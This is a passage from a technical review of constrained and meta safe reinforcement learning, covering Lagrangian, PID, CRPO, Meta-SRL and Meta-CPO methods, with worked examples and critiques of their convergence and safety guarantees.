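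What the multiplier does control is the average. Each update raises $\lambda$ by at least $\eta(J_C(\pi_t)-d)$, because replacing a negative number with zero can only increase it. Adding up $T$ updates and dividing by $\eta T$ gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(J_C(\pi_t)-d\big)\le\frac{\lambda_T-\lambda_0}{\eta T}.$$

As long as the multiplier stays bounded, the average excess over the limit across all $T$ policies so far goes to zero as $T$ grows, however far individual policies are from the limit. The usual theorems therefore concern a mixture policy, which picks one of the $T$ policies at random and runs it. Lu and colleagues point out that the user has to store every policy, and that the one picked may exceed the limit by a wide margin.

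Even the correct multiplier would not determine which policy to run, because at $\lambda=1$ the objective in the example is 0.5 for every $p$. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes this kind of failure its main objection to weighted rewards. It adds the multipliers to the state and keeps updating them. It proves that the resulting trajectories almost surely satisfy the constraints, but does not claim convergence to an optimal policy.

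Other theorems do establish convergence, but Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observe that the proofs rely on a multiplier that moves more slowly than the policy, so many policies may exceed the limit before the multiplier takes full effect. They compare the multiplier to an integral controller, which responds only to the running total of past errors. Such a controller lags, so in the two-action example the multiplier is still rising while cost is already falling. They added terms for the current excess and its rate of change, as in the PID controllers common in industry, and the oscillations in Safety Gym became much smaller.

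Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, still found oscillations and frequent violations with both the classical and the PID multiplier. Their controller, which treats changes in the learning process as disturbances to cancel, cut the number of violations by up to 74%.

Guarantees for the final policy now exist too. Lu and colleagues add a bonus for randomness to the reward, which makes the best policy unique for each value of the multiplier, and they pull the multiplier slightly towards zero. Bringing both the lost reward and the excess cost below $\omega$ then takes on the order of $1/\omega^{3.5}$ policy-gradient evaluations, ignoring logarithmic factors. For $\omega=0.1$, that is about 3,200 before constants. The theorem is an advance on guarantees for mixtures of policies, but it covers only the policy at the end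 of a long run.

### Switching between reward and cost

*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) has no multiplier. Each update is used either to increase reward or to reduce cost. With a tolerance $\kappa$, one round goes as follows.

1. Estimate the current policy's expected cost.
2. If the estimate is at most $d+\kappa$, add the policy to a list and take a step that increases reward.
3. Otherwise, take a step that reduces cost.

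After $T$ rounds, the algorithm draws one policy at random from the list and returns it. Either step can be any ordinary policy update, such as a TRPO step. If there are several constraints, the algorithm picks any one that the policy violates and reduces its cost.

The switch is immediate in both directions, and the starting policy does not have to be feasible. In the two-action example, with the same step of 0.2 and a tolerance of 0.05, the policy moves from 0.5 to 0.7 and back indefinitely. Every second policy exceeds the limit, by at most 0.2, and the list contains only the feasible policies.

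Xu and colleagues proved a guarantee for the policy that the algorithm draws. For finite sets of states $S$ and actions $A$, a suitable tolerance and sufficiently accurate estimates, both its expected loss of reward and its expected excess cost are at most of the order

$$\frac{\sqrt{|S||A|}}{(1-\gamma)^{1.5}\sqrt T},$$

with high probability. "Expected" refers here to the random draw from the list. The last policy, which a practitioner would normally keep, may not even be on it.

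The proof gives a somewhat stronger cost guarantee than the theorem states. A policy is listed only if its estimated cost is at most $d+\kappa$, so its true cost is at most that plus the estimation error. This bound holds for each listed policy, whereas the reward result holds only for their average. CRPO improves here on the Lagrangian mixture, which may contain policies far over the limit. The algorithm still has to try the policies that fail the test, which matters on a real robot.

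A second theorem covers policies that are two-layer neural networks. It adds an error that shrinks as $m^{-1/8}$, where $m$ is the network's width. That factor is still 0.1 at a width of 100 million, so the result seems best read as describing what happens as the width approaches infinity.

Xu and colleagues compared CRPO with a Lagrangian baseline on two small control problems, each with two constraints. In Cartpole, a cart balances a pole and incurs a cost for entering certain stretches of the track or letting the pole tilt by more than 6 degrees. In Acrobot, a two-link pendulum has to swing up without applying torque in certain situations. Both algorithms used TRPO steps, and the experiments used ten random seeds. CRPO brought costs below the limits sooner and then kept them close to the limits. The baseline also ended up within the limits, but its costs kept over- and undershooting them,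 even though the researchers had tuned its multiplier step size separately for each task. In Acrobot, CRPO produced almost the same curves with tolerances from 0.5 to 10.

### Five updates

These theorems all suit long training runs, but an inner loop is short. In the two-action example, with a limit of 0.5, the probability of the costly action changes over five updates as follows.

| | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
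|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lagrangian | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CRPO | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The example makes CPO look better than it would in most problems. With a single state, the distribution of visited states cannot shift, so the surrogate is exact, and there is no sampling noise. The example is still accurate about when each method responds to cost. CPO accounts for cost before the policy changes, CRPO responds one update later, and a Lagrangian method responds only as fast as its multiplier can grow.

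CPO's theorem is also the only one of the three that applies to each new policy individually. If the exact problem has a solution at every update, all five new policies have an expected cost of at most $d$ plus the permitted excess. That excess is 1.3 in the short-horizon example and 140 in the long-horizon one, where it makes the bound meaningless. The starting policy, which has to run first, has no guarantee.

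For the Lagrangian method, the inequality for the average still holds with $T=5$. In the example it gives an average excess of 0.32, which is exactly what the first five policies incurred. The two match because $\lambda_5$ records that excess, so this value is known only after the policies have run. The inequality gives a useful guarantee in advance only when $T$ is large compared with the largest value the multiplier can reach.

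CRPO's theorem is no better for a run this short. With 100 states, 4 actions and $\gamma=0.99$, the error term is about 9,000 at $T=5$, ignoring a constant that the theorem does not specify, and it would take 400 million updates to fall to 1. If the starting policy is well over the limit, the list may still be empty after five updates, leaving no policy to return.

The proof of CRPO's theorem suggests that starting closer to the best feasible policy would reduce the number of updates needed. One term in its error bound is the KL divergence between that policy and the starting policy, divided by the number of updates and the step size. With only five updates, this term can be small only if the two policies are already close.

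## Learning the starting policy and step size across a sequence of tasks, 2023

If CRPO needs fewer updates when it starts close to the best feasible policy, an outer loop can search for starting policies that are close to it. *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Ding et al., 2023) builds a method called Meta-SRL on this idea and proves the first guarantees for constrained meta-reinforcement learning.

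In this setting, tasks arrive one at a time. CRPO runs for $M$ updates in each task, and the outer loop then adjusts the starting policy and the step size before the next task begins. The outer loop is therefore an online learner, since it sets both in each round before their performance in that round is known. Each round contains a whole CMDP, hence the name. There is no separate test phase, so all $T$ tasks count towards the result, including the early ones, when the outer loop has had little to learn from.

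### What a closer start is worth

Let $\pi_i^*$ be the best feasible policy in task $i$ and $\phi_i$ the policy from which CRPO starts. The guarantee depends on the KL divergence between them, averaged over the states that $\pi_i^*$ visits:

$$D_i(\phi_i)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_i^*}\big[D_{KL}(\pi_i^*\,\|\,\phi_i)[s]\big].$$

Suppose for now that CRPO knows the value of every action exactly. If the current policy earns less than $\pi_i^*$, a reward update with step size $\alpha$ lowers the divergence by at least $\alpha$ times the shortfall, minus an error proportional to $\alpha^2$. A cost update does the same with the policy's excess cost in place of the shortfall. Since the divergence cannot go below zero, its starting value limits the total shortfall and excess that CRPO can run up over $M$ updates. Spreading that total over the updates gives the bound

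$$B_i=\frac{2}{\alpha M}\,D_i(\phi_i)+\frac{4\alpha\,c_{\max}^2|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^3},$$

where $c_{\max}$ is the largest reward or cost in a single step. For the policy $\hat\pi_i$ that CRPO draws from its list, both the expected shortfall in return and the expected excess over the cost limit are at most $B_i$.

Take 100 states, 4 actions, $\gamma=0.9$, costs of at most 1 per step and a divergence of 0.5. The bound is then

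$$\frac{1}{\alpha M}+1{,}600{,}000\,\alpha,$$

and the best step size brings it to about $2{,}530/\sqrt M$.

| Updates in the task | Bound on the excess cost |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1,131 |
| 100 | 253 |
| 64,000 | 10 |
| 6.4 million | 1 |

The largest possible cost in this example is 10, so the bound rules out nothing until CRPO has made at least 64,000 updates.

Cutting the divergence to a quarter halves the bound. With a divergence of 0.125, the bound is about 126 after 100 updates and falls to 1 after 1.6 million. This saving is real but modest compared with the size of the problem. A starting policy that picks each of the four actions equally often has a divergence of at most $\log 4\approx1.39$ from any policy, which gives a bound of about 421 after 100 updates. A meta-policy with a divergence of 0.5 lowers that to 253.

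For the bound to fall to 10 after five updates, the divergence would have to be about 0.00004, which means the meta-policy would already have to be almost identical to the solution. In a choice between two actions, a divergence that small is the difference between going left 50% of the time and going left 50.4% of the time.

Khattar and colleagues' proof also requires CRPO's tolerance to be at least as large as the bound. With 100 updates, the tolerance in this example must be at least 253. No policy can exceed the limit by that much, so CRPO never takes a step that reduces cost. The same is true for any run of practical length in this example that meets the theorem's conditions.

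The step size $\alpha$ that minimizes the bound is also tiny, about 0.00035 for five updates. In the version of CRPO that Xu and colleagues analyze, the policy computes its probabilities from a score for each action, and an update changes that score by $\alpha/(1-\gamma)$ times the action's value. With this $\alpha$, all five updates together can move a 50–50 choice to 54–46 at most.

The theorem therefore shows that the guarantee improves with the square root of the number of updates and with the square root of the divergence, but it gives no reason to expect a feasible policy after five updates, or after a thousand.

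### Minimizing the bound across tasks

In Khattar and colleagues' method, the outer loop minimizes the bound, whereas MAML trains the starting policy on the return of the adapted policy. Using that return here would be awkward because it is a nonconvex function of the starting policy and also depends on every switch that CRPO makes between reward and cost. The bound depends on the starting policy only through $D_i$, which is convex in the action probabilities, and online gradient descent has well-understood guarantees for convex losses. The idea of using each task's bound as the loss in one round of online learning comes from *Adaptive Gradient-Based Meta-Learning Methods* (Khodak, Balcan and Talwalkar, 2019), whose method also learns how similar the tasks are along the way instead of fixing it in advance.

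One advantage is that the outer loop never differentiates through CRPO, so it needs no meta-gradient or Hessian. The disputes about biased estimates of these therefore do not apply.

The drawback is that a policy can be close to every task's solution and still be a bad policy to run. When the states and actions are finite, the start with the smallest total divergence is a weighted average of the tasks' best policies:

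$$\phi(a\mid s)=\frac{\sum_i\rho_i^*(s)\,\pi_i^*(a\mid s)}{\sum_i\rho_i^*(s)}.$$

A policy that visits a state often has more influence on what the average policy does there. The outer loop's objective does not require this meta-policy to be feasible. Suppose a car comes to a fork, with a hazard on the left in half of the tasks and on the right in the other half. The average policy takes each side half the time, so its divergence from the best policy is $\log2\approx0.69$ in every task. No other starting policy has a lower average divergence, yet this one drives into the hazard in half of its episodes in every task.

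The outer loop cannot compute this average directly because it never has the best policies, only the policy that CRPO returned and the episodes that CRPO collected. After task $i$, the algorithm continues as follows.

1. Take the returned policy $\hat\pi_i$ as a stand-in for $\pi_i^*$.
2. Use the episodes to estimate how often $\hat\pi_i$ visits each state.
3. Take one or more gradient steps on the estimated divergence between $\hat\pi_i$ and the start, which gives the next starting policy $\phi_{i+1}$.
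4. Take one or more gradient steps on the estimated bound as a function of the step size, which gives $\alpha_{i+1}$.

Estimating the visits is harder than it looks, because the episodes come from all the policies that CRPO tried along the way, and few of them come from $\hat\pi_i$. One standard correction multiplies a probability ratio for every step of an episode, and the product can vary enormously. Khattar and colleagues instead use a method that Nachum, Chow and colleagues introduced in *DualDICE* (2019). It estimates a single ratio for each state and action,

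$$w(s,a)=\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\mathcal D}(s,a)},$$

where $d^\pi$ is the discounted share of time that the policy would spend on that pair and $d^{\mathcal D}$ is the pair's share of the data. If a policy would spend 20% of its time on a pair that makes up 5% of the data, the ratio is 4. The method does not need to know which policies produced the data.

It finds the ratio by an indirect route. For any function $z(s,a)$, define the residual $x(s,a)=z(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[z(s',a')]$, where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the policy's action there. DualDICE chooses $z$ to minimize

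$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[x(s,a)^2\big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[z(s_0,a_0)\big].$$

An algorithm can estimate both parts from data because they involve only recorded transitions, starting states and the policy's choices. Along a policy trajectory, the discounted residuals cancel except for the value of $z$ at the first step, so the second part equals the average of $x$ under $d^\pi$. The objective is then $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_{d^{\mathcal D}}[x^2]-\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[x]$, and its minimum for each pair is at the ratio $x=d^\pi/d^{\mathcal D}$.

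The starting policy must also give every action at least a small probability $\varrho$ in every state. If it gave an action no probability and the best policy used that action, the divergence would be infinite and the bound would be useless. With the floor, the divergence is at most $\log(1/\varrho)$, or about 4.6 for a floor of 1%. Khattar and colleagues call this a minimal requirement for any guarantee from CRPO, which is correct mathematically. But the floor can be dangerous for a robot. With a 1% floor, a robot at the edge of a ledge has at least a 1% chance of driving off under the starting policy, even if every earlier task has shown that it should not.

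The step size needs its own learner because the best one depends on how far the start is from the solution. Minimizing $B_i$ over $\alpha$ gives

$$\alpha_i^*=\sqrt{\frac{(1-\gamma)^3\,D_i(\phi_i)}{2M\,c_{\max}^2|S||A|}}.$$

When the divergence falls to a quarter of its previous value, the best step size halves. The divergence is unknown before a task begins, so the outer loop adjusts $\alpha$ from task to task by gradient descent on the estimated bounds. It updates the starting policy separately, which keeps both problems simple.

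### Guarantees averaged over tasks

How much the outer loop can help depends on how similar the tasks are. Khattar and colleagues define task similarity as the smallest average divergence that any single starting policy could achieve:

$$D^{*2}=\min_\phi\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^T D_i(\phi).$$

A small $D^{*2}$ means the tasks are similar, and it is zero when one policy is best in all of them. If the best policy goes left 80% of the time in one task and 60% of the time in another, the best starting policy goes left 70% of the time and $D^{*2}$ is about 0.024. For the two kinds of fork, it is 0.69.

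They measure success by two averages, the task-averaged optimality gap and the task-averaged constraint violation:

$$\bar R_0=\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^T\Big(J_i(\pi_i^*)-\mathbb{E}[J_i(\hat\pi_i)]\Big),\qquad \bar R_C=\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^T\Big(\mathbb{E}[J_{C,i}(\hat\pi_i)]-d\Big).$$

In an ideal version, the outer loop learns each task's best policy and its state visits once the task is over, and it knows $D^*$ in advance. Both averages are then at most of the order

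$$\sqrt{\frac1M\Big(\frac{\log T}{T}+D^{*2}\Big)}.$$

The term $\log T/T$ comes from having to learn a good starting policy, and it shrinks as the number of tasks grows. The similarity term remains even after infinitely many tasks, since the outer loop can do no better than the best fixed starting policy. Only more updates within each task reduce it.

The practical version has to work with CRPO's returned policies and DualDICE's estimates. With a fixed step size chosen to suit the whole sequence of tasks, the rate becomes

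$$\sqrt{\frac1M\Big(T^{-1/2}+\bar\epsilon+\hat D^{*2}\Big)}.$$

Here $\hat D^{*2}$ is the similarity of the returned policies, and $\bar\epsilon$ is the average error in the estimated divergences. Learning across tasks is also slower. Ignoring constants, $1/\sqrt T$ is 0.1 after 100 tasks, while $\log T/T$ is 0.046. After 10,000 tasks, $1/\sqrt T$ is about ten times as large as $\log T/T$.

The estimation error has three sources. The returned policy visits different states from the best one, it chooses different actions there, and DualDICE does not estimate the visits perfectly. To bound the error, Khattar and colleagues proved that a policy with nearly the best return is also close to some best policy. The proof assumes a condition on the shape of the functions involved, which they say practically all functions in applications satisfy, including deep networks. The error shrinks as $M$ grows,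 apart from DualDICE's approximation and optimization errors. But part of it shrinks like $h(1/\sqrt M)$, and they show only that $h$ is continuous, increasing and zero at zero, so the theorem does not give the number of updates needed.

This matters most when the inner loop is short. After a few small updates, the returned policy is still close to the starting policy, whatever the task's best policy is. The estimated divergence is then small and the tasks appear similar, because CRPO has barely changed the policy. The theorem's error term covers this case, but an outer loop that uses these estimates learns mostly from the starting policies and step sizes it set earlier.

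For learned step sizes, Khattar and colleagues state a faster rate. They also let the best start drift from task to task, and they measure relatedness, $\hat V^2$, as the average divergence from a moving sequence of starts. When the outer loop has exact information about each finished task, their bound is of the order

$$\frac{\hat V}{M^{3/4}\sqrt T},$$

which goes to zero as tasks accumulate, however unlike they are. This cannot be right in general. Suppose that a coin flip decides in each task whether left or right earns the reward, and that cost plays no part. No starting policy is right more than half the time on average, and CRPO returns the starting policy itself with probability $1/M$, so some shortfall remains after any number of tasks. The proof appears to lose a factor of $T$. A term that grows with the step size arises in every task, but the derivation counts it only once. Counting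 it $T$ times removes the $\sqrt T$ from the rate and leaves $1/\sqrt M$ times the relatedness, much as with a fixed step size.

Khattar and colleagues found a gap in the original proof for CRPO. A listed policy may exceed the cost limit by up to the tolerance, so it can earn more reward than the best feasible policy. If the listed policies did so by a wide margin, the list could be too short for errors in the estimated costs to average out. They added an assumption, which they do not consider a strong one, to limit this margin. Estimating action values also adds a term to the bound that neither the starting policy nor the step size can reduce. In the example with 400 state-action pairs, this term is about $301/\sqrt M$, or 30 after 100 updates, so even a perfect start would leave the bound above 10.

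Like any average over tasks, the task-averaged violation lets slack in one task offset a violation in another, as with the two policies that cost 4 and 16 against a limit of 10. Ni and Kamgarpour therefore count this method among those that satisfy the constraints only in expectation.

The proof gives a somewhat stronger result than the definition requires, though. It bounds each task's excess by $B_i$, which is never negative, and then averages these bounds, so the result also holds if one counts slack as zero when averaging the violations. The average can still hide a weaker guarantee for a task unlike the others. For example, take the run of 6.4 million updates and two tasks with divergences of 0.1 and 0.9 from a shared starting policy. With the step size that suits their average divergence, the bounds are 0.6 and 1.4, which average 1, as before.

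### Experiments with five to ten updates

Khattar and colleagues tested the method in four simulated environments. In Frozen Lake, the agent must reach a goal on a grid of 16 tiles without falling into a hole. Acrobot is a two-link pendulum, and the other two environments involve robots.

| Environment | Tasks | What varied | What incurred cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 10 | position of the holes | falling into a hole |
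| Acrobot | 50 | mass and balance of the links | swinging a link in a prohibited direction |
| Half-Cheetah | 100 | target speed | holding the head away from a set height |
| Humanoid | 250 | walking direction | arm angles far from 45 degrees |

Every baseline also used CRPO, but each started from a different policy. One started from random parameters and another from a policy trained on a single earlier task. A third started from the plain average of policies that CRPO had trained from random starts, and a fourth, Follow the Average Leader, averaged the earlier policies as the tasks came in. The researchers ran each method ten times on a test task, with eight updates of five episodes each in Frozen Lake, five updates in Acrobot and about ten for the robots.

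Each environment had a version with similar tasks and one with dissimilar tasks. In the similar version of Frozen Lake, nine grids each differed from the first by one tile. The policy from a single earlier task and Follow the Average Leader both did about as well as Meta-SRL there, with almost no violations. This is expected because almost any earlier solution is a good start when the tasks are nearly the same.

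In the dissimilar versions of all four environments, Meta-SRL earned high rewards and brought cost under the limit sooner than the baselines. In Acrobot and Half-Cheetah, the policy from a single earlier task reached high rewards but did not satisfy the constraints within the updates allowed. With the humanoid, that policy met the constraint but did not learn to walk well. Plain averaging did badly with both robots. Khattar and colleagues put this down to interference, since the parameters learned in different tasks varied widely.

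These results are encouraging, but they do not test the theorem. For Frozen Lake, which has 64 state-action pairs, the bound after eight updates would be about 360 at $\gamma=0.9$ and a divergence of 0.5, even with the rewards scaled down to at most 1. The cost limit in the experiment was 0.3. The method evidently adapts far faster than the theorem guarantees, and the theorem does not explain why. The other three environments have continuous states, but the theorem applies only to finite tables.

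The experiments also don't show which part of the method helps. In Frozen Lake, Meta-SRL differs from Follow the Average Leader by weighting policies by their state visits and by adapting the step size, and no experiment changes one without the other. The descriptions of the similar and dissimilar humanoid tasks give the same range of walking directions, 45 degrees to either side, so it is unclear how the two versions differed. Every baseline runs CRPO, so the experiments compare starting policies and give little evidence of how CRPO compares with CPO or a Lagrangian method as an inner loop.

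Neither the theorem nor the experiments require CRPO's intermediate policies to be feasible, and Khattar and colleagues named zero constraint violation as a goal for future work. Yuan and colleagues (2025) pursued that goal in *All-Time Safety and Sample-Efficient Meta Update for Online Safe Meta Reinforcement Learning*, where tasks also arrive one after another. They applied a mask to the learned policy that makes unsafe actions very unlikely, which is nearly the opposite of guaranteeing every action a minimum probability. They used Meta-SRL as a baseline in Frozen Lake, Acrobot, Half-Cheetah and Hopper. Xu and Zhu (2025) also used CRPO with a learned starting policy as a baseline, under the name Meta-CRPO, in *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*.

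## Differentiating through a constrained trust-region update, 2023 to 2024

Unlike Khattar and colleagues, Cho and Sun train the meta-policy on the return of the adapted policies, as MAML does, and they also limit the cost of those policies. Their method, Meta-CPO, uses constrained policy optimization (CPO) for every update in both loops. Training therefore requires the derivative of a CPO step, which is harder to compute than that of a gradient step because a CPO step is the solution of an optimization problem.

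### CPO in both loops

One round of training goes as follows.

1. Draw $N$ tasks and give each one a copy of the meta-policy, $\phi_i^0=\theta$.
2. In each task, run the current policy for several episodes, estimate its reward gradient, its cost gradient and its excess over the cost limit, and take a CPO step with a backtracking line search. Do this $K$ times.
3. Estimate the average return and average cost of the adapted policies, and the gradients of both with respect to $\theta$.
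4. Take one CPO step on $\theta$, again with a line search.

The inner step is the standard one, $\phi_i^{k+1}=\phi_i^k+x$, where $x$ solves the linearized CPO problem at $\phi_i^k$. As before, $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of reward and cost, $c$ is the excess over the limit, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence.

The outer step has the same form. Let $F(\theta)$ be the average return of the adapted policies, $G(\theta)$ their average cost and $c_\theta$ the excess of that average over the limit. The change $y$ in the meta-policy's parameters solves

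$$\max_y\;\Big(\frac{dF}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}y\quad\text{subject to}\quad \tfrac12y^\top Hy\le\delta_\theta,\quad c_\theta+\Big(\frac{dG}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}y\le0.$$

The formula for this step contains a single inequality for the average cost, so slack in one task can again offset a violation in another. This is a weaker condition than the intersection of the tasks' constraint sets, which Cho and Sun say the step finds.

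The outer constraint does not cover the meta-policy $\theta$ either, because it limits cost after $K$ steps, while the first batch of episodes in a new task comes from $\theta$. Ni and Kamgarpour therefore count Meta-CPO among the methods that enforce constraints in expectation and do not address safe exploration at test time.

### Differentiating the solution of an optimization problem

The solution $x$ depends on the current parameters through $g$, $b$ and $c$. Holding $H$ fixed, the chain rule gives the Jacobian of one inner step, the matrix of derivatives of the new parameters with respect to the old ones:

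$$\frac{d\phi^{k+1}}{d\phi^k}=I+\frac{\partial x}{\partial g}\nabla^2J+\frac{\partial x}{\partial b}\nabla^2J_C+\frac{\partial x}{\partial c}\,b^\top.$$

The second derivatives that make MAML expensive are still there, and cost now adds a second Hessian. The last term is simpler because the gradient of the excess is just the cost gradient $b$. The meta-gradient multiplies $K$ of these Jacobians together:

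$$\frac{dF}{d\theta}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big(\frac{d\phi_i^1}{d\phi_i^0}\Big)^{\!\top}\cdots\Big(\frac{d\phi_i^K}{d\phi_i^{K-1}}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla J_i(\phi_i^K).$$

For $dG/d\theta$, the cost gradient $\nabla J_{C,i}(\phi_i^K)$ takes the place of the last factor.

That leaves $\partial x/\partial g$, $\partial x/\partial b$ and $\partial x/\partial c$, which describe how the solution of an optimization problem shifts when its data change. One could record every iteration of the solver and differentiate through all of them, but this takes a lot of memory and computation. Amos and Kolter (2017), in *OptNet*, differentiated the conditions that the solution satisfies instead. These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which identify the optimum of a convex problem. For the CPO step with $H=I$, they are

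$$g=\mu x+\nu b,\qquad \mu\big(\tfrac12\|x\|^2-\delta\big)=0,\qquad \nu\,(c+b^\top x)=0,$$

together with the two original constraints and the requirement that $\mu$ and $\nu$ not be negative. The first equation balances the reward still to be gained against the pull of the two constraints. The other two mean that a multiplier can be positive only when its constraint holds with equality.

If $g$, $b$ and $c$ change slightly, the new solution has to satisfy the same equations. Differentiating them gives a linear system for the change in the solution:

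$$\begin{bmatrix}\mu I & x & b\\ \mu x^\top & \tfrac12\|x\|^2-\delta & 0\\ \nu b^\top & 0 & c+b^\top x\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}dx\\ d\mu\\ d\nu\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}dg-\nu\,db\\ 0\\ -\nu\,(dc+x^\top db)\end{bmatrix}.$$

For example, setting $dc=1$ and $dg=db=0$ and solving for $dx$ gives the effect of the excess. Training only needs the product of the transposed Jacobian with a gradient vector, which a single solve with the transposed matrix gives. Amos and Kolter also reuse the matrix factorization from the search for the solution, so the derivative takes almost no extra computation.

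Their work covers quadratic programs, which have a quadratic objective and linear constraints. A CPO step instead has a linear objective and a quadratic trust region. Cho and Sun therefore use cvxpylayers, which handles a much wider class of convex problems. Agrawal, Amos and colleagues released this software with *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers* (2019). It converts the user's problem into a standard form called a cone program, solves that, differentiates its optimality conditions and converts the result back. Both conversions are affine maps, which are easy to differentiate.

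### A step with two parameters

Take the earlier two-parameter example of a CPO step, in which only the first parameter raises cost, and allow steps of length up to 1:

$$\max_x\;x_1+x_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x\|\le1,\quad x_1+c\le0,\quad c=-0.1.$$

Without the cost constraint, the best step would be $(0.707,0.707)$. The current policy is only 0.1 below the cost limit, so the constrained solution is about $(0.1,\,0.995)$, which uses the whole safety margin and puts the rest of the step's length into the second parameter. The multipliers are $\mu\approx1.005$ and $\nu\approx0.90$.

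When the excess changes by $dc$, the last row of the linear system reduces to $dx_1=-dc$. The middle row keeps the step at length 1, which requires $0.1\,dx_1+0.995\,dx_2=0$, so $dx_2\approx0.10\,dc$. If the policy starts 0.01 closer to the limit, the first parameter moves 0.01 less and the second about 0.001 more.

When the constraint is slack, $\nu$ is zero. Every term on the right-hand side that involves $b$ or $c$ has a factor of $\nu$, so these terms vanish. Small changes in the cost data then don't affect the solution, and its derivative with respect to $c$ is zero. For example, a policy with a margin of 0.9 takes the same step as one with a margin of 5.

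At $c=-0.707$, the unconstrained step just touches the cost constraint, and the derivative does not exist because $dx_1/dc$ is 0 on one side and $-1$ on the other. The last row of the matrix is all zeros, so the system has no unique solution. In this case, the software from Agrawal and colleagues returns a least-squares solution, which they describe as a heuristic. A step rarely lands exactly on this point, but a policy that moves back and forth across it from batch to batch will get meta-gradients that jump.

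### What the meta-gradient contains about cost

To find the meta-gradients in this example, suppose that the reward gradient $(1,1)$ and the cost gradient $(1,0)$ are constant, so both Hessians are zero, and that the inner loop takes one step. The table shows how the adapted policy's return and cost change with each of the two starting parameters.

| Excess $c$ at the start | Inner step | Gradient of adapted return | Gradient of adapted cost |
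|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 (slack) | (0.71, 0.71) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| −0.1 | (0.10, 0.99) | (0.10, 1) | (0, 0) |
| +0.5 | (−0.50, 0.87) | (−0.58, 1) | (0, 0) |
| +1.2 (recovery) | (−1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

In the two middle rows, the inner step ends exactly on the limit wherever it starts. The adapted policy's cost therefore does not depend on the starting policy, so the meta-gradient of that cost is zero, and the outer constraint cannot use tasks like these to adjust the meta-policy. In a real network the gradients change during the step, so the meta-gradient would be small rather than zero.

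The return can still depend on where the start lies relative to the limit. At an excess of 0.5, the first component of the return gradient is negative because half of the step's length goes into reducing cost, and a start nearer the limit would leave more of it for reward. At an excess of −0.1, this component is positive because the step has a little unused margin to cross first. It passes through zero at $c=0$. An outer loop that follows this gradient will therefore place the meta-policy at the cost limit, with no safety margin for errors in the estimates.

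In the worst case, shown in the bottom row, the excess is 1.2, which no step of length 1 can remove. The inner loop instead takes a recovery step, whose length and direction don't depend on the size of the excess. The return gradient is therefore the same as it would be without the inner constraint, and following it would take the meta-policy further over the limit. Only the outer constraint can prevent this, but it applies to the average cost across tasks, so it may permit the move if other tasks have enough slack to keep the average below the limit.

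With five inner steps, a task can pass through several of these rows. A task that starts with an excess of 1.2 has 0.2 left after one recovery step, and the next step can remove the rest and also increase reward. The policies run before then still exceed the limit.

### The argument for monotonic improvement

The abstract of Cho and Sun's paper announces a theoretical analysis "demonstrating guaranteed monotonic improvement". The argument has three steps.

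It starts from the known result for trust-region updates. In each task, the return of $\phi_i^{k+1}$ exceeds that of $\phi_i^k$ by at least the predicted gain minus a penalty on the KL divergence between them. Averaging over tasks gives a lower bound on $\Delta\bar J$, the average gain from an inner step. The second step asserts that, as long as the inner updates stay within the meta-policy's trust region, the updated meta-policy does at least as well as the adapted policies:

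$$J(\theta_{n+1})\ge\bar J(\phi^{k+1}).$$

From this, Cho and Sun conclude that

$$J(\theta_{n+1})-J(\theta_n)\ge\Delta\bar J,$$

and they state that the same analysis applies to cost.

The second step is false in general. Return to the car at the fork, with a hazard on the left in half of the tasks and on the right in the other half, and let the return be the probability of taking the clear side. The meta-policy goes each way half the time. After one inner step, each adapted policy takes its own task's clear side 60% of the time, a change with a KL divergence of only 0.02. The adapted policies have an average return of 0.6. A single meta-policy that goes left with probability $p$ has an average return of

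$$\frac{p+(1-p)}{2}=0.5,$$

whatever $p$ is. No outer update of any size can make the meta-policy as good as the adapted policies. If it could, the tasks would not need adaptation in the first place.

The claim about cost fails in the same way. If each crossing of the hazard costs 10 and the limit is 4.5, the adapted policies are feasible, with an expected cost of 4, but every meta-policy has an average cost of 5, which is over the limit. A guarantee for the adapted policies therefore does not extend to the meta-policy, which has to run first.

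If $J(\theta)$ instead means the return after adaptation, the second step holds in this example, but the conclusion does not. The return after adaptation stays at 0.6 from one round to the next, even though the inner step gains 0.1 each time.

It is also unclear whether the meta-policy's own return should rise. In the toy case used earlier to explain MAML, the best policy without adaptation is at 0.8 and the best start for adaptation is at 0.2. Moving from 0.8 to 0.2 lowers the combined return before adaptation from −0.40 to −1.30, but raises the combined return after adaptation from −0.21 to −0.06. An outer loop that guarantees monotonic improvement in $J(\theta)$ could not make this move.

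A weaker guarantee does hold when the meta-gradient is exact and the outer constraint is slack. In that case, a small enough step along the meta-gradient will not lower $F$, the average return after adaptation. This is the ordinary guarantee for gradient ascent, and it does not bound cost. Cho and Sun also say their steady learning curves agree with the analysis, but those curves are evidence only about the three environments tested.

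### Euclidean distance in place of KL divergence

Cho and Sun replaced the KL metric with Euclidean distance in their implementation because, they report, cvxpylayers handles only a limited number of parameters and cannot be combined with the memory-saving tricks that CPO normally uses. Their trust region therefore limits how far the parameters move rather than how much the policy changes. Even a correct theorem about KL trust regions would not apply directly to this implementation.

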